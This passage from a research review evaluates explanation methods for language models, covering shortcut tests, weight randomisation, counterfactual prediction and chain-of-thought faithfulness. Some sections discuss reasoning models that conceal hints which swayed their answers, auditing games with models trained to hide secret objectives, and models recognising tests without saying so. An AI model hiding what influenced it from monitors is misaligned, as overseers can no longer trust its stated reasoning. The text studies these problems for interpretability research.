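Agreement supports an explanation when the methods address the same question, differ in their construction and replacement rules, and are each known to be right reasonably often. The last condition matters because, if each method in the ten-token example found the most important token only 20% of the time, independent agreement would raise the chance of being right to just 36%. To learn how often a method is right, researchers need cases where they already know part of the answer, and comparing methods doesn't provide such cases.

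Agreement between some methods should count for more than agreement between others. If integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP choose the same top word, a researcher has learned little, because they usually rank words similarly. Comparing LIME with deleted words to integrated gradients with several baselines would be a better test, particularly if the same word ranked first each time. That would at least rule out a result produced by a single baseline. The researcher should also report how often the methods would agree by chance, which depends on the length of the text and the number of top words compared.

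Disagreement can be more informative than agreement when two methods are meant to estimate the same quantity. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate SHAP, yet their average correlation for DistilBERT on SST-2 was 0.04. Noise from unimportant words probably doesn't fully explain this, since consistent agreement on just the top two words of a 20-word sentence would give a correlation of about 0.19. Unless the two implementations define a missing word differently, at least one of them must be a poor approximation for this model, though the correlation doesn't show which.

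## Tests against human judgement and planted answers

Researchers have looked for a standard outside explanation methods to find out how often a method is right. Some ask people which words matter, or how good an explanation seems. Others train a model to rely on a cue they chose. Still others change a model's prompt, measure what happens, and test whether an explanation would have helped to predict it.

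### Words that people mark

SST-2 has sentiment labels for single words as well as whole sentences, and many papers have scored attribution methods by how well they match the word labels. Other papers argue from a single example. Ju and colleagues describe one such case, based on a business review containing the phrase "used to be my favorite". The developers of contextual decomposition preferred their method to leave-one-out and integrated gradients because only theirs marked "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative. A person would read the phrase that way, but this is no evidence that the model did.

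To show how far a model can depart from a human reader, Ju and colleagues trained a BERT model on RACE, a dataset in which each item has a passage, a question and four possible answers. The model chose the right answer 65.7% of the time. When they replaced every question with an empty string, the model kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases, and in most of those its confidence fell by less than 0.1. Choosing at random would have reproduced the original answer 25% of the time.

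One RACE question is about an author's attitude to industry awards for quieter appliances, and the options are "suspicious", "positive", "enthusiastic" and "indifferent". An annotator would mark the question as important, because a person needs it to know what the attitude is towards. If a model picks "positive" from the tone of the passage and the options, a faithful attribution must give the question almost no weight, and the annotator will think the attribution is wrong. A method that highlighted the question anyway would agree more closely with the annotator, even though it would explain the model less accurately.

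The 64.0% may include predictions in which the model used the question, since it might use the question when it is there and fall back on the passage when it isn't. Blanking the question is a removal test, and Ju and colleagues themselves argue that an unchanged answer is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning. But their argument requires only some cases where the model doesn't use the question, and the small changes in confidence suggest there are many.

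Human annotations can still be useful for evaluation. Gradients and leave-one-out don't use the annotations, so if their highlights match what people marked, the match probably reflects something about the model. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because either the method or the model may have departed from human reasoning.

### Ratings by people and by language models

Human-marked answers could still be a useful standard if matching them made explanations more helpful to people. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) tested this on HotpotQA, where systems answer a question from parts of ten Wikipedia articles and select the sentences that support the answer. The public leaderboard ranks systems by joint F1, which measures how closely the answer and selected sentences overlap with the annotators'. It is a proxy score, an automatic substitute for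 the quality that people would perceive.

Schuff and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ratings for ten leaderboard systems and five artificial ones, such as one that paired correct answers with random sentences. Each of 75 crowdworkers saw 25 questions with the output of one system. They rated, among other things, whether the explanation helped them judge the answer and whether it helped them understand how the system had reached it. Most rank correlations between automatic scores and human ratings were below 0.5. Automatic scores for the answers tracked people's ratings of correctness, but no automatic score for the explanations tracked any single human rating.

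The correlation between joint F1 and the ratings also fell over time, from moderately positive among early submissions to weak or negative among later ones. Schuff and colleagues attribute this to Goodhart's law. The evidence is thin, because each 12-month window contains few of the ten real systems and each system had only five raters. The later systems may also have been too similar in quality for raters to tell apart, which would lower the correlation even if no one had gamed the metric.

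Even a perfect match with human ratings wouldn't show that an explanation is faithful. Schuff and colleagues assume faithfulness so that they can study what users can perceive. Ratings aren't a reliable measure of usefulness either. In an experiment that Schuff and colleagues cite, people rated one decision-support system as more helpful and trustworthy but performed better with another.

Human ratings are also slow and expensive to collect. *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-5.4 to rate explanations instead. The explanations covered models of tabular data, such as records of telephone customers who might cancel their contracts. GPT-5.4 took four roles, from machine-learning developer to end user, and scored each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, actionability and faithfulness.

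To validate GPT-5.4's ratings, 48 people rated four text explanations of one customer's case on eight qualities. This gave 32 pairs of average ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.693 between people and GPT-5.4. Pooling different qualities makes this figure less informative than it seems. If people and GPT-5.4 both gave every explanation about 6 for clarity and about 3 for transparency, the pooled correlation would be high even if they never agreed on which explanation was clearer. Within single qualities, the correlation ranged from 1.0 for simplicity and transparency to −0.894 for actionability. Each of these figures is based on only four explanations, and Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call them exploratory.

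A more basic problem with the faithfulness ratings is that GPT-5.4 had to judge how closely an explanation reflected the model's real reasoning without being able to run the model. It received the explanation, the name of the explanation method, and a description of the task, the data and the type of model, sometimes with the prediction and a few input values. The explanation method accounted for about 87% of the variation in its ratings, and SHAP was rated highest. GPT-5.4 also rated explanations of logistic regression as more faithful than explanations of other models. A judge that knew only the reputations of SHAP and logistic regression could have produced the same pattern. The practitioners in Krishna and colleagues' study chose KernelSHAP for similar reasons.

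The faithfulness ratings barely correlated with a removal test (−0.127) but correlated strongly (0.749) with a measure of how stable an explanation is when the input changes slightly. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues acknowledge that the strong correlation may partly reflect SHAP being both more stable and better rated than LIME. They recommend using a language model for large-scale screening alongside human studies. This is reasonable for judging clarity or simplicity, but neither the human raters nor GPT-5.4 had the information needed to judge faithfulness.

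### Planted shortcuts

An experimenter can know some of what a model relies on by deciding it in advance. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) presents a procedure for doing this with shortcuts, simple cues that predict the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. For example, BERT classifiers trained on IMDb reviews learn to largely ignore the rest of the text when a review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10".

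Bastings and colleagues start with an ordinary dataset and invent tokens that never occur in it, such as #0 and #1. They copy some of the texts, insert the tokens at random positions and set the label by a rule, regardless of what the text says. The additions make the dataset 20% larger. They tried three rules:

- Single token: #0 or #1 alone determines the label.
- Token in context: #0 or #1 determines the label only if another special token is also present.
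- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

For two-token rules, they also insert single special tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that no token predicts the label by itself.

Next they check that the model has learned the rule. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, models trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained on the original data were 50% accurate, so nothing else in the texts revealed the label. Results were very similar when the shortcut contradicted the text's original label.

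To score an explanation method, they count how many of its top-ranked tokens belong to the shortcut. With $k$ tokens in the shortcut and $D$ the set of test texts,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{|\text{top}_k(x) \cap \text{shortcut}(x)|}{k}.$$

A method that ranks one of two shortcut tokens first and an ordinary word second has a precision of 0.5 on that text. The table gives some of the results for BERT and an LSTM, a recurrent network.

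| Model and method | SST-2, single token | SST-2, token in context | SST-2, ordered pair | IMDb, single token | IMDb, token in context | IMDb, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient (length) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT, gradient (mean) | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
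| LSTM, gradient (length) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The first two rows use the same gradients. A gradient has one number for each dimension of a token's embedding, which researchers have to reduce to one number per token. On BERT, scoring tokens by the length of the gradient vector found the shortcut almost every time. Scoring them by the mean had a precision of about 0.4, presumably because positive and negative numbers cancel. The choice of baseline mattered as much for integrated gradients. On BERT, the method's precision for the single-token shortcut in IMDb reviews was 0.59 with a baseline of zeros, 0.99 with mask tokens and 0.28 with padding.

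A method that did well on one shortcut often did poorly on another. On the LSTM, gradient times input always found the single token in IMDb reviews, but its precision was 0.35 for the token in context. The length of the gradient was nearly perfect on the LSTM for single tokens in film reviews, but its precision was only 0.37 for single tokens in a dataset of Wikipedia comments and about 0.5 for two-token shortcuts. To find both tokens of the token-in-context shortcut in the Wikipedia comments, users would have had to read down to 26th place in its ranking, on average. Apparently it ranked one of them near the top and the other far below.

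Bastings and colleagues recommend using the length of the gradient to find simple token combinations in BERT classifiers. A removal test might have led them to reject gradients, since the plain gradient had the lowest comprehensiveness of any real method when Zhou and Shah tested a RoBERTa classifier.

The results come from a single training run for each model and test only the top of the ranking. The planted tokens are also easy to spot. A procedure that highlighted every token missing from the original dataset would score almost perfectly on all three rules without using the model. A natural shortcut, such as the name of a film director who happens to get good reviews, would already appear in the dataset, so that procedure would miss it.

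### Randomising the model's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues introduced a weight randomisation test, which replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and compares the explanations before and after. The weights contain what the network learned in training, so explanations that stay the same are unlikely to help find faults in it. A procedure that never uses the model should fail this test. For the linear function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights produce a new explanation. In deep networks, Adebayo and colleagues either randomise the layers cumulatively until the whole network is random, or randomise one layer and leave the rest unchanged.

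The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) also describes a companion test, which trains a second model on shuffled labels and compares its explanations with the original model's. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested passed fully. Many methods produced a sensible-looking picture of a handwritten zero even for a network trained on random labels that classified digits no better than chance.

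Later work questioned how general these failures are. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that they depend partly on the data, since methods that fail can pass on modified tasks. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) compared an image classifier with a BERT classifier trained on SST-2. For images, much of the explanation's structure survived randomisation because the multiplier in integrated gradients (the difference between input and baseline) adds the picture's outlines whatever the weights are. For text, the explanations changed immediately, and their median similarity to the originals was close to zero with or without the multiplier. Kokhlikyan and colleagues explain that the multiplier's effects mostly cancel when the scores are summed across embedding dimensions to get one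 number per token.

The choice of similarity measure can also change the result. For images, Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that explanations from the original and randomised networks had almost no rank correlation but were still similar on a measure of visual structure.

If text explanations change so easily, passing the test is weak evidence in their favour. A method that used the weights only to seed a random-number generator would pass, and its highlights would be noise. Failing isn't always conclusive either, at least when only some layers are random. Suppose the lower layers give each word a number $e_i$ and the top layer has a single weight $w$:

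$$f(x) = w\,(e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n).$$

Word $i$ contributes $we_i$. Replacing $w$ with a random value changes the size of every contribution, and perhaps the sign, but not which word contributes most. Ranking words by the size of their contributions would be correct for both the original and the randomized model, yet the method would appear to ignore the weights because the ranking stays the same.

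### Predicting the effect of an edit

People usually want an explanation when a language model does something odd and nobody knows why, and tests with invented tokens or random weights are far from that situation. An explanation can still imply a prediction that someone can check. For example, if misleading names in a program caused a model's mistake, changing the names should remove the mistake. Counterfactual simulatability measures how well an explanation helps an observer predict what the model would do on a changed input.

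Earlier tests of this type mostly planted a hint in the prompt. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline called CHIVE to find behaviours that nobody had planted. It runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and samples 30 responses to each. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, flags unexpected behaviour and looks for the cause by trying different edits to the prompt, usually 10 to 15. For each edit, it samples 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

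In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). Given the values 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma described the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. After CHIVE renamed the parameters to a and b, Gemma misstated it in 1 of 30.

Karvonen and colleagues turn such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they drop those in between. The gap protects the labels from sampling noise, since the standard error of a difference between two sets of 30 responses can reach 13 points. They also filter out claims with vague causes, with edits that changed several things at once, or with effects that didn't recur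 when another agent made the same edit. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B, a smaller model. The main results were similar without the filters.

Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict which claims were true. In the baseline condition it saw only the transcript and the claim. In the others it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read activations, the internal values a model computes as it processes text:

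- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes the activation at a chosen token in free text.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a small set of features, each with a short description.

The table gives results for the claims about Gemma, including repeats with two other predictors. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5.

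| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B either. Karvonen and colleagues had another model, Claude Fable 5, optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but this didn't improve the results. The researchers had little reason to want this outcome, since Karvonen led the earlier work on activation oracles and the three co-authors helped develop the natural-language autoencoder.

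The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. For the natural-language autoencoder, a judge model found an explicit statement of the cause for 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised AUROC by only 0.001.

Sometimes the autoencoder's descriptions misled the predictor. In one example, Gemma requested data for a streaming channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers. The predictor concluded that the default setting didn't matter and got the claim wrong, although it had been right with the transcript alone. Since xqc is a famous streamer, the descriptions may have been accurate about what the activations contained.

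The three tools could only read activations. If the predictor could edit the prompt, it would run the experiment it was supposed to predict, and changing the model's internal values would come close to that. Karvonen and colleagues therefore excluded methods that intervene on the model, so their result doesn't apply to such methods. They also don't know the highest attainable score, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit. The missing information might be available from the model's weights, or from the same activations with better tools.

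Counterfactual simulatability also depends on the observer. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to other models, which predicted the effects of edits. Weak observers did better with the explanations than with the transcript alone, but strong ones did worse, because the explanations were often specific, confident and wrong. A high score also does not establish faithfulness in the usual sense. For example, the explanation "It was misled by the parameter names" correctly predicts what renaming them will do, but does not show how the names led to the wrong range inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, and define an explanation as a testable claim about behaviour.

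### From planted behaviours to natural ones

Similar tools have been clearly useful in auditing games, where researchers usually fine-tune a model to have a hidden quirk, such as a secret objective, and measure how much a tool helps an investigator discover it. Karvonen and colleagues think the tools succeed there because a planted quirk shows up as something that doesn't belong in the conversation. In one game, where the model has to keep a word secret, a successful strategy is to list the concepts active where the model's reply begins and pick one that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour, however, is usually part of the prompt, along with many other concepts that are active for good reason.

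This explanation is plausible, but besides whether someone planted the behaviour, the two settings also differ in how much the transcript reveals. In an auditing game, the model conceals its quirk, so the transcript may reveal little and a tool can add a lot. In CHIVE, the cause is in the transcript, and predictors already do well without help. But this strong baseline can't fully explain why the tools didn't help in CHIVE. In a version of the test that included Qwen3-8B's written reasoning, Karvonen and colleagues kept only the claims about which the transcript-only predictor was unsure, and the tools still didn't help. Running the same prediction task on a model with a planted quirk would be a more direct comparison.

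Some researchers argue that such tools are better at suggesting hypotheses than at deciding between them, a claim CHIVE doesn't test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour, and the models named the published cause within three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. Four cases is a small sample, and Karvonen and colleagues knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess.

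Success with a planted answer is evidence about a natural case only to the extent that the two cases are similar. In Bastings and colleagues' tests, adding a second token to the shortcut lowered a perfect score to 0.35, even with the same type of model and the same film reviews. Moving from an invented token to ordinary words, or from a fine-tuned secret to a behaviour the model learned in general training, is a larger change and needs its own evidence. Failure is more informative. If a method can't find a token that completely determines the label, there is little reason to trust it with subtler cues in the same type of model.

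A developer who suspects that a BERT review classifier relies on a director's name therefore has fairly good grounds for using the length of the gradient, because the suspected shortcut is a single word and the model is the type that was tested. Developers also use activation-reading tools to check whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so in its output. The tools' success at finding planted secrets is much weaker support for that use. No simple prompt edit can settle whether the model recognised the test, and the tools didn't help on the CHIVE claims, which a prompt edit could settle.

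## Scoring explanations that the model writes itself

A written explanation such as "The review is positive because the acting is great" doesn't score the input words, so researchers can't delete the highest-scoring 10%. It can also contain words that aren't in the input. For these reasons, as Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) note in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, researchers can't simply reuse the tests for highlighted words.

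An explanation written after the answer can't have influenced it. A chain of thought comes first and becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its answer, so it can influence the answer without describing how the model reached it. Asking for an explanation may also change the answer, and Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which asking lowered accuracy.

### Planting a hint

In a hint test, the experimenter records a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then adds a line suggesting a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the experimenter checks whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues used tests of this type to draw attention to unfaithful reasoning in 2023, and Chen and colleagues used them in 2025 on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer.

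*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) quotes an earlier finding that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 74.8% for the same model. Its average across 12 open-weight models was 69.7%, based on 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer, with a range from 39.7% to 89.9%.

Different hints and questions may explain part of the gap for DeepSeek-R1, but the definition of "acknowledges" matters too. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* applied three classifiers to 10,276 chains of thought: a keyword search, a keyword search combined with a language model, and Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge. Their agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.42 depending on the type of hint, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For hints that tempt the model to agree with the user, the combined classifier accepted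 883 texts that Sonnet rejected, while Sonnet accepted only two that the combined classifier rejected. Some classifiers require only a mention of the hint, while others require the text to present it as a reason for the answer. The choice of classifier also affects comparisons between models. In *Lie to Me*, GPT-OSS-120B leads OLMo-3.1-32B-Think by 3.9 points with Sonnet as the judge and by 22.8 points with the combined classifier.

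A text can pass the test even if the hint did not play the role that the text describes. For example, a chain of thought might settle on B for other reasons and mention the professor only in a final check. A text can also fail when the hint had little effect. Suppose a model is nearly evenly split between two answers, and the hint raises the probability of B from 0.48 to 0.52. If the model always gives its most probable answer, it switches to B, and the text fails if it doesn't name the hint as the cause, even though the hint shifted the probability by only four percentage points.

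### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an omitted hint often shows only that the explanation is incomplete, because a short text can't report everything that influenced an answer. They ran the hint test on three small models, and in every setting at least 80% of the texts failed. They then applied other metrics to the failed texts. By one of these, a chain of thought is faithful if replacing it with dots changes the answer. In many settings, more than 20% of the failed texts were faithful by this metric, and the share reached up to 60%.

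They also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the text. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer for question $x$ with chain of thought $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the question with the hint and the chain of thought that the model writes for it. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)\bigr], \qquad \text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)\bigr].$$

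The indirect effect is measured by giving the model a question without the hint, along with a chain of thought written under the hint's influence. For the professor hint, this effect differed reliably from zero in all nine combinations of model and dataset, even though the chains of thought didn't mention the professor.

So the text did affect the answer, but it could still mislead a reader. The professor's opinion might lead a model to write a one-sided argument for B, and that argument might then lead it to answer B. Removing the argument would change the answer, but a reader couldn't learn from the argument that the professor's opinion had prompted it. Someone monitoring the model for undue influence would need to know that.

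Zaman and Srivastava's other evidence is that models often mention the hint if they get more attempts. They drew 128 samples per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ samples mentions the hint. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint, it was close to 0.9 at $k = 16$. They argue that a steady rise with $k$ suggests incomplete reporting rather than occasional luck, but the chance must rise with $k$ whenever the model mentions the hint at all. If each sample independently had a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance at $k = 16$ would be $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$, yet a user who reads one explanation would see no mention of the hint 87% of the time. When hints were hidden in metadata or in the formatting of examples, drawing more samples hardly raised the chance of a mention for the small models.

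The judge in these experiments was weak. It agreed with manual labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the texts it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of all the texts that mentioned the hint. These figures imply that about 16% of the texts mentioned the hint, so a judge that always answered "no mention" would have been right about 84% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the comparison with other metrics on texts that contained no hint words, and their conclusions held.

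### What training on hints improves

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train models to admit the influence of hints and, like Cheah and colleagues, also penalise false admissions. A second language model, the monitor, reads the chain of thought and predicts what the first model would answer without the hint. The score is

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false positive rate})},$$

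where recall is the share of influenced answers that the monitor detects. Training rewards texts that lead to correct predictions. When a text fails, the model rewrites it to state the influence openly. After training, one model that had sided with a user on a moral question wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

Karvonen and colleagues cite this work as a warning about narrow tests, because the method gained 35 points with hints but only 2 on more general questions. The general test measures whether the chain of thought helps a second model predict the answer to a related question, such as one with "most" changed to "least".

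The original paper supports the warning, but the two figures are on different scales, since the 35 points are G-mean and the 2 points are accuracy. Hints changed 35% of one model's answers on MMLU, a set of exam questions. If recall on MMLU rose from 20% to 60% while the false positive rate stayed at 5%, G-mean would rise by 32 points but accuracy by only 14. Hase and Potts also made the general questions deliberately hard by keeping only those on which the two models disagreed about the correct answer.

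The figures don't measure transfer either, because Hase and Potts trained separate models for the two settings, though they report seeing no transfer between the settings. On two of the four datasets in the main general test, the improvement came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict even without the chain of thought. On MMLU there was no improvement.

Within the hint setting, the training carried over to new hints and datasets, but hardly to hints against an answer. G-mean rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. A high score after hint training is therefore weak evidence about influences that nobody planted. Karvonen and colleagues report broader transfer from training on the natural behaviours that CHIVE found.

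### Editing the input

Atanasova and colleagues test explanations by inserting words into the input. In one example, a model is given a description of a man in a black suit and judges whether "A tall person in a suit" follows. It answers "neutral". When the experimenters insert "blue" before "suit", it answers "contradiction" and gives the explanation "A man is not a tall person." The explanation fails the test because it doesn't mention "blue", the word that changed the answer.

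In 2023, Atanasova and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations mention inserted words that change its prediction. They used four types of model and three datasets, and inserted either text from a trained editor model or random adjectives and adverbs. The highest failure rates per dataset were 37.04%, 51.90% and 59.04%. The first is the product of two rates. Some insertion changed the prediction for 67.31% of the inputs, and 55.03% of those inputs had an explanation that failed to mention it. Trying more insertions can raise the failure rate but not lower it, because one failure is enough to count an input. Atanasova and colleagues tried 16 per input with each method, and warn that the rates don't estimate unfaithfulness overall. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) reuses the test with 20 insertions per input.

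When inserting a word changes a model's answer, the word may not be the model's reason for the new answer. It could instead make the model focus on another part of the sentence. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and consider it rare, but they did not test it. They think the explanation should mention the word anyway, because adding it changed the prediction. A pass is also ambiguous, because a model that copies the input into its explanation will always mention the inserted word.

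Atanasova and colleagues' other test builds a new input from the explanation, much as sufficiency tests keep only the highlighted words. In ComVE, a model chooses which of two sentences contradicts common sense. The experimenters replace the sensible sentence with the model's explanation and expect the same choice. Between 22.7% and 40.3% of explanations failed. Some may have failed because pairing an ordinary sentence with an explanation is unusual. An explanation may also pass regardless of its content if the remaining sentence is absurd enough to look wrong beside almost anything.

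### Truncating and corrupting the reasoning

Experimenters can also change a chain of thought and see what the model then answers. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a model of 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks. In one test, they cut the chain of thought off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another, they had a different model put a mistake into one sentence and let the original model continue from there.

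In one question, 30% of a population owns at least one television, and 24% of those people own at least four. The correct answer for the share of the whole population that owns at least four is 7.2%. When the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

The table gives results for five tasks. Each score is the area over the curve that plots how often the answer stays the same, so a score of 0 would mean the answer never changed.

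| Task | Score, truncation | Score, added mistake | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning is corrupted, this suggests that it had reached the answer before finishing the text. But on ARC Easy, the model got 96% right without any written reasoning, so it could answer most questions regardless of the text. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after a conclusion can still be faithful. They also found that larger models scored as less faithful on most tasks, perhaps partly because larger models can answer more questions without written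 reasoning. A model can also correct an added mistake in the sentences that follow, which would be a sign of careful reasoning.

A change in the answer can also be interpreted in more than one way. It shows that the model uses the text, but the one-sided argument prompted by a professor's hint would pass the test for the same reason. The model may also react to damaged text in ways it wouldn't react to its own writing. *LIFT* (2025) suggests that truncation reduces this problem because it adds no unnatural step.

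Lanham and colleagues used two more tests to look for hidden reasoning. Replacing the chain of thought with dots brought no gain in accuracy, so extra computing time alone didn't explain the benefit of the text. Rewording the chain of thought left performance similar, so the benefit apparently didn't depend on information hidden in the exact wording. The test with dots is weaker evidence because the model hadn't been trained to use dots for useful computation.

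### Self-consistency or faithfulness

All these tests compare some of a model's outputs with others. Parcalabescu and Frank argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that such tests therefore measure self-consistency, not faithfulness.

Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure, CC-SHAP, that also takes into account how the input contributes to the output. It computes Shapley values for each input token twice, once for the answer and once for the explanation, and takes the cosine similarity of the two lists. Nobody has to decide whether a text "mentions" something. But CC-SHAP only compares which input tokens the answer and the explanation depend on, and doesn't assess the explanation's content. "Positive, because the acting is great" and "Positive, because the acting is dreadful" might both depend heavily on the word "great" in the input. Parcalabescu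 and Frank present CC-SHAP as a measure of self-consistency too.

One reply is to change the model's weights. Tutek and colleagues train the model to forget the content of one reasoning step, then check whether its answer changes. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* points out that this method can only test knowledge that the text states, so it misses anything that shaped the text without appearing in it. The planted professor would be an example.

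*Position* (2026) argues for training language models to be self-consistent. It treats the tests by Chen, by Lanham and by Hase and Potts as forms of self-consistency and proposes using them as training objectives. That makes sense if users mainly want explanations that predict behaviour, which is how Karvonen and colleagues define a good explanation. Training for consistency doesn't answer Parcalabescu and Frank's objection, because a model can become more consistent by changing its answers to fit its explanations. Part of Hase and Potts's gain on general questions came from changed answers.

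### Testing the metrics on edited models

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, test the metrics themselves by editing what a model believes to control the reason for its answer. For example, they make one copy of a model believe that Rihanna is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer "No" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. A metric applied to the first copy should score the explanation "She is a researcher" higher than "She is a lawyer". The share of such pairs that a metric ranks correctly is its diagnosticity, which Chan and colleagues used for token attributions.

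The table shows the chain-of-thought metrics on three of the four tasks for 7- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen and Gemma.

| Metric | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma | Multi-step, Qwen | Multi-step, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
| Dots | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
| Added mistake | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
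| Rewording | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 | 0.510 | 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.490 | 0.540 |

Choosing at random would score 0.50. Rewording did best, beating chance significantly in five of eight measurements across all four tasks. No metric beat chance significantly on the multi-step questions. On simple facts, the test with dots did very well for Qwen and very badly for Gemma, so a good result on one model is little reason to trust the metric on another.

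The input-edit test scored 0.000 everywhere, but this looks worse than it is because the test gives only a pass or fail, the two explanations usually tie, and a tie counts as a loss. On simple facts with Qwen, the test with dots scored 0.008 when it recorded only whether the answer changed, and 0.824 when it measured the change in probability. Ties probably account for most of that difference.

The fourth task, on analogies, is less informative because the edits apparently failed. If an edit works, the edited model should assign a higher probability to the matching explanation than to the other one, but for the analogies it did so less than half the time. In the main experiments, the researchers also constructed the explanations themselves and changed the models' beliefs by stating the new facts in the prompt. A metric might therefore score the right explanation higher because it resembles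 the prompt. As with invented tokens in film reviews, the known cause is much simpler than most natural ones. Sun similarly points out that the standard of faithfulness in such validation tests remains tied to particular tasks.

### Training on one metric and measuring the others

If the metrics measured the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve the rest. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* tested this with three models, two datasets and six metrics. For each question, the researchers sampled several chains of thought, scored them with one metric and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring chain. They then measured how the other metrics changed.

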